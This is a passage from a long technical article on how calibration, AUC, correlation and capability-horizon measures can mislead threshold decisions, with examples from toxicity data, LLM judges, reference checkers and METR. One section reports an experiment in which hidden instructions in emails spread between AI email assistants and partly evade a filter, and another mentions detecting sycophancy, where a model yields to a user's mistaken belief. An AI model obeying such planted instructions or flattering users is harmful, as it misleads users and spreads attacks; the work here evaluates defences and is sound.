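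A bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but other forecasts can do equally well. If the score covers only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20, someone who believes the risk is 60% gets the same score whether they say 25%, 60% or 99%. A good bounded score is therefore no reason to trust a model's high probabilities, and an operator who later moves the cut-off to 0.5 has to test the model again.

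### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases that turned out badly doesn't work as a way to focus on important cases, because it rewards always predicting the bad outcome. In the example of P and Q, 1,600 of the 4,000 cases are positive. On those cases alone, a forecaster who says 100% every time gets a perfect Brier score of zero. Similarly, if a company judged a safety filter only by the attacks it should have stopped, a filter that blocked every message would look ideal.

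*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or economic growth only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. It compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything that could be known in advance, with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.61 against 2.12. The ideal forecaster can't foresee most of the chance variation that makes an outcome extreme, so its forecasts tend to be too low in those cases.

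The same thing happened with real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that allowed for changing economic conditions was better than a simpler one over the whole period, but when Lerch and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, the simpler model was better on every score. All four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hardly believable.

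Gneiting and Ranjan proved the general result in 2011. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, it stops being proper, and forecasters do best by exaggerating the probability of the heavily weighted outcomes. Their remedy puts the weight on thresholds instead. A forecast of rainfall implies a probability that rainfall will be at most *z*, for every amount *z*, and each of these probabilities has its own Brier score. The threshold-weighted score is

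∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise, and *w*(*z*) is the weight on that threshold. Someone who cares about floods can give weight only to large values of *z*. Dry days still count, because a forecaster who predicted a flood on a dry day gets a poor score for it. In the simulation, this score restored the correct order, with 0.018 for the ideal forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

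The thresholds in this formula are amounts of rain, while those in the bounded Brier score are cost ratios. Both scores avoid the dilemma because they are computed from every case, whatever its outcome.

### Calibration for decisions

The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between each stated probability and how often the event then occurs. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that it can overstate the harm miscalibration does. In their example, half the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, but the events happen 20% and 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.2, yet a user with a cut-off of 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of it. A user with a cut-off of 30% would wrongly act on the 40% forecasts and lose an average of 0.05 per case.

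Hu and Wu propose calibration decision loss, the most that any user could gain, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, by replacing the stated probabilities with the true frequencies. This loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the expected calibration error. A very small calibration error therefore means that no user could gain much from the replacement, while a large one may or may not matter to a particular user.

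Averages can hide miscalibration too. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts of how long patients stay in hospital. Such forecasts are usually called calibrated if half of all stays are shorter than the forecast median, 90% are shorter than the forecast 90th percentile, and so on. Forecasts can meet this definition even if they are too short for some patients and too long for others. But a hospital that books a new patient whenever a current one seems likely to leave within three days will tend to act on the forecasts that are too short, and will overbook.

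Threshold calibration requires predicted and observed frequencies to match separately for the cases on each side of every possible cut-off. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for correctly predicting the average loss of any threshold decision. It doesn't ensure that the loss is low. A forecaster who gives every patient the hospital's overall distribution of lengths of stay is threshold-calibrated but can't help anyone choose between patients.

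*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found a similar problem in Jev, a detector of alignment failures in AI systems. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 across 31 benchmarks combined, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, against about 0.074 expected from chance alone. Jev ranked cases well, but its average probability often differed from the benchmark's base rate. Choosing a new cut-off from ten labelled examples raised the median F score from 0.706 to 0.793. But on labels that the researchers had validated, the original cut-off of 0.5 did just as well.

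### Measures that are both testable and actionable

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) ask that a calibration measure be testable, meaning that a limited sample is enough to estimate it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees that users lose little by trusting the forecasts. Expected calibration error is actionable but not generally testable. If a model gives every case a slightly different probability, each probability occurs only once, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of how often the event happens at that probability.

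Another measure, distance from calibration, has the opposite problem. It is the average amount the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event happens in 75% of cases, and a model gives slightly under 75% when it will happen and slightly over 75% when it won't. The distance is almost zero, because changing every forecast slightly, to 75%, would make them calibrated, but a user with a cut-off of exactly 75% would be wrong every time.

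Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error instead. It is the largest gap, over all intervals of forecast probabilities, between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events, divided by the size of the whole sample. For a user at any cut-off, reinterpreting the forecasts could reduce average loss by at most twice this error, provided that higher forecasts still count as higher risks. That condition excludes odd rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that if users act on the exact forecasts, no finite sample is large enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general without some such restriction.

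Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, avoid the restriction by having users round each forecast to a grid before acting on it. Many cases then share a forecast, so outcome frequencies can be measured. No reinterpretation of the resulting decisions could save a user more than four times the value of their calibration measure. The measure's estimation error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and shows that it is both testable and actionable.

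These guarantees cover the worst case over many decisions, so they are loose for any one user. If Bairaktari and colleagues' measure were 0.02, the guarantee would be a loss of at most 0.08 per case, which is more than the entire regret of P's user at a cut-off of 0.12. A user can instead adjust the cut-off. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the best cut-off for a user who knows only how large the calibration error might be. It mainly adjusts cut-offs near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

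None of these measures would help anyone choose between P and Q. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both score zero on every measure. Only regret or net benefit shows which distinctions between cases a user needs.

### When full-range scores are right

Full-range scores make the most sense for forecasts with unknown users. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the threshold as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. Thresholds also change over time, as they have for tamoxifen. The developer of a general-purpose model may have some customers who screen for cancer, where misses are worse than false alarms, and others who filter spam, where losing a genuine message may be worse than letting spam through.

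But users usually know something about their threshold. In the example, P is at least as good as Q at every cost ratio from 0 to 0.5, so a user who knows only that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm can choose P. If every ratio from 0.05 up to some limit gets equal weight, P stays ahead until the limit reaches about 0.57. The tamoxifen thresholds differ by a factor of almost two but cover less than 2% of the full range. Where users fall into separate groups, a bounded score for each group would be more informative than one average. Even a full-range average requires a choice of weights; the Brier score and log loss, for example, weight thresholds differently.

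A better argument for full-range scores is that they need less data. In a test with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, about 320 cases would be enough to detect the difference between P and Q in the full Brier score. The bounded score would need about 2,200 cases, and regret at 0.12 alone would need about 4,500. The full score needs fewer cases here because it measures a different, larger gap, which favours Q. P is the better choice for the user at 0.12, so more data on the full score would only make that user more confident in choosing Q wrongly.

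The statistical argument against restricting scores to certain thresholds is much stronger when one forecaster is better everywhere. Lerch and colleagues found that threshold-weighted scores had little or no advantage in detecting the better forecast, even in simulations designed to suit them. At very extreme thresholds, they could mislead. If no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gave extreme events the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low.

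## Experiments in which a better score gave worse decisions

P and Q were invented, so they can't show how far scores and decisions diverge in practice. Five studies from 2026 measured both on the same systems. A higher score came with worse decisions in some cases and hardly any change in decisions in others. One study also contains good evidence for the opposing view.

### Easy cases in the test

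Developers often have a language model write several answers to a prompt and use a second model, the judge, to pick the best one. This is close to a threshold decision, because each comparison of two answers depends on whether the difference in their quality is above or below zero. Developers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted quality labels across a dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge that passes this check also makes good choices.

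The experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four ordinary answers from versions of Meta's Llama models and one deliberately bad answer. GPT-5, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg calculated "recovery", the judge's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best answer.

With the bad answers included, the judge's correlation was 0.82 and its recovery was 67.2%. Among the four ordinary answers alone, the same judge's correlation was 0.47 and its recovery was 21.0%. A team that tested the judge on the mixed set and then used it on similar answers would expect two-thirds of the possible gain and get about a fifth. GPT-5 picked the best of the four ordinary answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

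Even the correlation of 0.47 came mostly from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts get poor answers from every model. A judge that gives low scores to all answers to those prompts will agree with the labels overall, even if it can't pick the best answer to a given prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

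Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it tied two answers to the same prompt 66.5% of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, however well it can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

Having GPT-5 choose the better of two answers recovered some of the lost information. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy ones. With four answers to choose from, direct comparisons did much better than separate scores in a test with incomplete data, but worse in a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the cost.

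Improving the correlation did not reliably improve the choices. When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to fit the labels better, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. This is expected because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores has little effect on which answer comes first.

The quality labels in this study are only proxies. The four answers came from several models and settings, while many developers sample one model repeatedly. Landesberg piloted repeated sampling from one model on only 24 prompts and found a correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of just 2.2%.

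### Evidence about a different quantity

A benchmark can also mislead when it doesn't measure what the decision depends on. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* tests for this by grouping candidates with the same benchmark evidence. A group is "mixed" if its members need different actions.

One dataset was Tox21, a collection of laboratory toxicity tests on chemical compounds. The benchmark evidence was a compound's results on seven tests of how it affects hormone-related receptors. The decision depended on an eighth test, which measured whether the compound activates p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. The mixed rate was 97.9%, which sounds worse than it is because a single exception makes a large group mixed. A rule that gave each group its more common outcome was wrong about only 1.19% of new compounds. However, the seven tests contributed little to that low error rate. By the paper's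 calculation, the best rule based on them would make 85% as many errors as giving every compound the same answer.

The alternative was to decide without the eighth test only when at least 50 earlier compounds had the same seven results and all of them had the same outcome on the eighth. Every other compound was given the eighth test. False decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027%.

The same approach worked on JARVIS, a public collection of materials data. The benchmark evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, which indicates how stable the material is. The decision was whether its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded a set value. Across 15 models, false decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128%.

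These reductions came almost entirely from measuring the missing quantity. The cautious rule decided only 0.66% of the Tox21 compounds and 2.46% of the JARVIS materials without a further measurement, and the study counts every measured case as correct. All the remaining errors were therefore among the few unmeasured cases, of which about 4% were wrong in Tox21 and 5% in JARVIS. The Tox21 error rate is higher than the original rule's 1.19%, but it is based on only about 15 compounds per trial, with fewer than one error on average.

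The extra measurements are worth making if each one costs less than 1.18% of the cost of a false decision in Tox21, or less than 20.7% in JARVIS. If a false decision costs $10,000, those limits are $118 per compound and $2,070 per material. The Tox21 limit is much lower because the original rule made few errors, so nearly all of the measurements confirm the decision it would have given.

Other evidence can cost much less than measuring every case. A classifier given only the seven Tox21 results could confidently decide 1.55% of compounds. When also given their chemical structure, it decided 92.0%, with 0.95% false decisions.

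In all 50 JARVIS trials, the model with the smallest average error on formation energy was not the one that did best under the cautious rule. In one trial, the model with the smallest average error led to 613 false decisions and the alternative workflow led to none. The paper describes this trial as representative, but its methods section says the case studies were the trials with the largest differences. The alternative workflow also had extra measurements, so the 613 errors don't show the effect of model choice alone.

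The paper accepts that formation energy and band gap are different properties, so a benchmark on one would not be expected to settle a question about the other. Ambiguity was lower when the benchmark was closer to the decision. Another test used eight classifiers' predictions, accuracy and confidence on clean images of handwritten digits to judge whether they would still be right on blurred or noisy copies. A median of 22.7% of cases were ambiguous.

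Safety tests can have the same weakness when their labels record a convenient substitute for the harm. DonkeyRail is a public filter against AI "worms", messages with hidden instructions that an AI email assistant copies into its replies, spreading them to other assistants. It flags replies that share too much wording with the emails the assistant has read. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that DonkeyRail's main classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on the original test. But its labels matched the presence of a fixed role-play phrase, not whether a message had changed what another assistant did.

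Xiao measured behaviour instead. The experiment used a hidden instruction for an assistant to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. The instruction counted as spreading only if the next two assistants each added seven to a new number. With GPT-6 Luna as the assistant, 19 of 72 versions spread. The filter missed 8 of those 19 and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (36%), compared with 1.9% of harmless items on the original test. Its AUC for telling the 19 harmful replies from the legitimate ones was 0.64.

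Half of the legitimate tasks asked the assistant to quote a text or reuse a template, and these produced 68 of the 70 false alarms. The 36% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary email, where people may quote much less. Xiao also tested only one kind of hidden instruction, and a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, never followed it. The more general result is a proof that a score with a perfect AUC for one label can have any AUC, from 0 to 1, for another. Anyone relying on a high AUC for a substitute label therefore needs separate evidence that the label tracks the harm.

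The clearest reversal comes from *Just Ask Jev*, the study of a detector of alignment failures. One of its benchmarks is meant to measure sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, but the official labels recorded whether the model's answer was correct. Showing the detector the true answer raised its AUC on those labels from 0.54 to 0.94. On labels that recorded whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.29, which is worse than guessing.

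### Errors at the cut-off

Even with the right labels, AUC doesn't verify the error rates at a particular cut-off. DonkeyRail's developers published these rates for 21 versions of the filter, and Xiao found that at least one of the two was wrong for every version. The software had estimated the rates by drawing a straight line between points on the ROC curve instead of counting the items above the cut-off.

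The largest reported error was for a version that used a single measure of shared wording and could give only two scores. Suppose those scores are 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0 flags everything, so the false positive rate is 100%. Any cut-off above 0, up to and including 1, flags only the items that scored 1, so the false positive rate is 1.5%. That is the true rate at 0.5, but estimating it from a straight line between the rates at 0 and 1 gives about 50%. The published rate was 50.0%, while a direct count gives 23 false alarms in 1,500 items, or 1.5%.

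For the main classifier the mistake was small, since the published rate was 2.2% and the true rate was 1.9%. The mistake did not affect the AUC of 0.998. In both examples the mistake made the filter look worse than it was, so a developer relying on the published rates might have rejected a version that did well on that test.

A false positive rate counted correctly on one set of cases may not hold for new ones. Xiao used 192 legitimate replies to Luna's tasks to choose a stricter cut-off, aiming for a false positive rate below 2%. The cut-off flagged none of those replies, but it flagged 15 of another 192 that had new request templates and document formats. It also caught only one of the 19 harmful replies. For Sol's replies, a cut-off chosen in the same way flagged none of the first set and 69 of the second.

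The best cut-off also varied for Jev. Its median AUC across 31 benchmarks was 0.886, but the cut-off with the best F1 (the usual version of the F score) had a median of 0.35, below the default of 0.5. That difference is weak evidence of a fault, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a best cut-off of about 0.42 here. But fitting a cut-off to half of each benchmark's examples raised the median F1 to 0.822, slightly higher than with the ten examples described earlier. Much of the gain came from four benchmarks with automatic scoring rules, where Jev ranked cases well but gave them low probabilities. None of it came from benchmarks with validated labels, so some of the apparent need for new cut-offs may come from poor labels.

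*Just Ask Jev* compared Jev and a standard automatic scorer with human judgements of whether various models had complied with harmful requests. Jev had the higher AUC, 0.971 against 0.929, but at the cut-offs in use the two agreed with people about equally well. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, were 0.809 and 0.811. For answers from GPT-3.5, the two had equal AUCs, but Jev's kappa was 0.668 against the standard scorer's 0.790. Even the best possible cut-off would have raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688. Two ROC curves can have the same area under them but different shapes, so one classifier may have no cut-off as good as the other's.

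### When the average ranks systems correctly

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tested tools that check academic papers for fabricated references. It used 1,119 references, of which 606 were invented or contained errors. For eight language models, it compared F1 at the default cut-off of 0.5 with the best F1 at any cut-off. Switching to the best cut-off raised F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points for seven of the eight. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 by 8.22 points, but also raised its false positive rate from 10% to 34%. The models' ranking by F1 did not change.

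The cut-off mattered so little because the models reported only a few confidence levels. Few references lay close to 0.5, so moving the cut-off changed few decisions. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have had to change something else, such as the prompt. In a smaller test with four models, rewording the prompt lowered the false positive rate by 4 to 37 percentage points, with the largest drop in GPT-5.1, from 58% to 21%. The ranking of the models again stayed nearly the same. In this study, the average was a fairly reliable guide to which model was better on the test, but not to how many false alarms an operator would get.

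Changing the labels affected the ranking much more than changing the cut-off did. About a quarter of the bad references cited real papers with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. Conferences differ on whether these count as fabricated. When Kim and colleagues treated flags on such references as false accusations, 16 of the 20 tools and tool combinations changed rank, and a different one came first.

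The ranking by F1 also depends on the base rate. In the main test, 54% of references were bad, but the researchers estimate that only about 2% are bad in real submissions. The last column below shows what share of each model's flags would be correct if 2% of references were bad.

| Model | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | F1 in the test | Correct flags at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
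| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.893 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.766 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.727 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.627 | 16.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest F1 of the twelve language models in the main comparison, but its flags would be the most reliable. Suppose a conference has 10,000 references, 200 of them bad. Choosing DeepSeek-V3.2 over Gemini 2.5 Pro for its higher F1 would catch 87 more bad references but raise about 6,390 more false alarms, or 73 for each extra catch. That would be worthwhile only if missing a bad reference did more than 73 times as much harm as checking a good one.

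F1 can also improve over time while false alarms increase. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same prompt and settings, and its F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.890. In September it caught 90.6% of bad references, up from 75.2%, but its false positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. If 2% of references were bad, the share of its flags that were correct would have dropped from about 18% to 11%.

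Some comparisons don't depend on the base rate or the cost ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more bad references than DeepSeek-V3.2 and wrongly flagged far fewer good ones, so it is the better choice for any user who accepts the test's labels. In 15 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve language models, one model was at least as good on both error rates. F1 always ranks such pairs correctly, because it rises when a model catches more bad references or wrongly flags fewer good ones. In the other 51 pairs, one model caught more bad references and the other wrongly flagged fewer good ones, so the better choice depends on the base rate and the cost ratio.

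Landesberg also found a case where the aggregate score ranked systems correctly. On a shared set of 500 prompts, overall correlation put five judges in the same order as recovery did.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
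| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts, which is closer to the decision, would have put the second and third judges in the wrong order. Five judges are too few to show that the overall correlation is generally the better guide. But these judges all scored the same answers to the same prompts, so no judge could benefit from getting easier cases, and some of the gaps between them were large. In the main experiment, the drop from 0.82 to 0.47 came from changing the answers while keeping the same judge.

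A team could therefore have relied on the overall correlation to choose among these five judges. But the correlation is a poor guide to how much of the possible gain a judge recovers, which the team would need to know to decide whether to use a judge at all. Claude Sonnet 4 came second but still missed more than half of the possible gain.

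## How precisely a test can place a model relative to a threshold

A test can measure a model's average performance precisely and still leave it unclear whether the model is above or below a capability threshold. Even very easy tasks help estimate the average, but the model's position relative to the threshold depends mainly on tasks it could plausibly solve or fail. A benchmark may contain few of those tasks. The test of models A and B had 50 out of 1,000.

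### Item response theory and test information

Item response theory is the statistical framework behind many school and licensing exams. It places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. In a common version, the chance that a model solves an item is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model four units above solves it 98% of the time.

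The precision of an ability estimate depends on the test information, which is the sum over all items of *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). The standard error is one over the square root of this sum. An item that the model solves half the time contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (for *a* = 1), while one it solves 98% of the time contributes 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. Testers learn little from the easier item because they can almost always predict the result. Model A's 700 easy tasks, of which it solved 98%, carry about as much information as 55 tasks it would solve half the time.

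This calculation assumes that one ability explains performance on every item. If that were true, the more able of two models would have the better chance on every task, and results on easy tasks would be weak evidence about performance on hard ones. Models A and B don't fit this assumption, since A is better at the easy tasks and B at the threshold-level ones, by margins too large to be chance. When abilities are this uneven, a company can safely judge threshold-level ability only from threshold-level tasks.

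### Error at the cut score

In educational testing, the conditional standard error is the error of measurement at a particular level of ability. An exam can have a small error for average students and a large one for the strongest. For a pass-or-fail exam, the error at the pass mark matters most, and publishers should report it under testing standards.

Model B's overall score of 83.5% on 1,000 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, but its score on the 50 threshold-level tasks has a margin of about 14 points. It solved 30 of those 50 tasks, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that. B's true rate on threshold-level tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, a range that includes the company's 50% line.

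Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. To reduce it from 14 points to 2.3, the company would need about 1,740 threshold-level tasks. It might need fewer if the observed rate is far enough from the line. About 92 tasks would be enough to separate an observed rate of 60% from the line, but an observed rate of 52% would take about 2,400.

Exam boards also measure classification consistency, the share of test takers who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of a test. Suppose the company gives a model two different sets of 50 threshold-level tasks and applies the 50% rule to each. If the model's true rate is 60%, the two results agree about 89% of the time. If it is 52%, they agree about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. For model A, with a true rate near 4%, they almost always agree.

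Average consistency can be high even when results near the threshold are close to random. If nine out of ten models are as far from the threshold as A and the tenth has a true rate of 52%, the average is above 95%.

### Acting on the chance of a crossing

A company doesn't have to be sure that a model has crossed a threshold before acting. The rule for the ADNEX cut-off applies here too, with the chance of a crossing replacing the chance of cancer. Suppose missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as adding an unneeded safeguard. The cost ratio *c* is then 1/(1 + 20), so the company should act whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 4.8%.

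A third model solves 20 of the 50 threshold-level tasks. Its observed rate of 40% is below the 50% line, but its true rate may not be. With a uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, the true rate after the test follows a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 31. This gives about an 8% chance that the true rate is above 50%. That is more than 4.8%, so the company must treat the model as over the line.

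Twenty is the lowest count at which the company would act. For a model that solves 19, the chance is 4.6%, just too low to act on. In practice, a 50% rule with 50 tasks becomes a 40% rule. With 500 tasks, the company would act at 232 or more, about 46%. A developer who wants to avoid needless safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for more threshold-level tasks.

The result depends on the prior. The uniform prior gives the model an even chance of being over the line before testing, which may be too high for a small update to an old model. If the company had set this prior chance at 10%, keeping the probabilities evenly spread on each side of the line, the same 20 successes would bring it to about 1%, and the company would not act. It would act only if the prior chance had been at least 36%. Reasonable people can disagree about the prior chance, so a company that chooses its prior after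 seeing the results could justify either decision.

### Rare failures and repeated runs

Some thresholds concern failures that should almost never happen, such as a safety filter letting through instructions for a weapon. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". It follows from setting the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. Seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is thus compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand, at which a filter would miss about 1,000 of a million attacks. To bound the rate at one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

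Running the same tasks again is an easy way to get more trials, but the repeated trials aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. If each attempt had succeeded independently at its fitted probability, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

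Suppose a model always solves a third of 50 tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. One attempt at each task gives a margin of about 14 points. Six attempts at each would reduce it to 6 points if all 300 were independent, but the correct margin for new tasks of the same kind is about 12. Likewise, if attempts at the same task nearly always agree, the rule-of-three bound for 300 clean attempts on 50 tasks is closer to 3/50 than to 3/300.

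### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. The horizon isn't how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

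METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. This is the item response formula with log₂ *t* as the difficulty, β as the slope and α/β as the ability, so each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty.

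At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. At the 80% horizon the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β. If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. One of the method's main developers explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a model can do better on long, difficult tasks and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The extra successes make the whole curve flatter, including the part that describes short tasks. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, because a two-parameter curve's errors at one end affect its estimates at the other.

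METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. The January note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, the number the rule of three gives for a 1% failure rate. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### "At least 16 hours"

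METR calculates its intervals using the resampling method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It repeatedly resamples task families, tasks within them and attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It becomes very wide when the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because some samples then contain few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls.

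| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

These models are all from Anthropic. The January note gives the figures for Opus 4.5 and leaves open whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses.

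METR gave only a lower limit for Mythos Preview. According to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of the 228 tasks were at the longest lengths. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

Shorter tasks can't make up for the shortage. With a slope of 0.7, a one-hour task gives about a fifth as much information about a model with a 16-hour horizon as a 16-hour task does, and a four-minute task gives about one sixty-fourth. Even these figures assume that the curve has the same shape at every task length. Having few tasks also makes the estimate sensitive to individual results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon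 significantly.

Suppose a company had a rule that it must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete 40-hour tasks half the time. METR's figure of 16 hours is below that threshold, but the interval extends well past it. If 16 hours is the best estimate and the uncertainty above it follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model's horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 7%. This rough figure is probably too low, since METR's 16 hours is a minimum. With the cost ratio from the earlier example, the company should strengthen its safeguards even at 7%.

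### Errors in the scale

Resampling doesn't capture errors in the human times. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%.

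Nguyen and Fithian did not assume a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, especially for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their estimates for those systems were outside METR's 95% intervals.

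A flat stretch is a bad place for a threshold because a tiny gain in ability or a small error in measuring it can change the horizon several-fold. Current models are far beyond 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that new, longer tasks could also have flat or steep stretches, and a company wouldn't know about them when it wrote its rule.

Most of these problems have little effect on METR's main result, the trend across models. The models' horizons range from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error in any one horizon barely changes the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is less stable when the tasks change. METR's enlarged suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The January note describes the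 long-run trend as more important than the horizon of any particular model. That priority is reasonable for researchers who forecast AI progress, but a company deciding whether to release one model depends on the estimate for that model.

### Why measurement is getting harder

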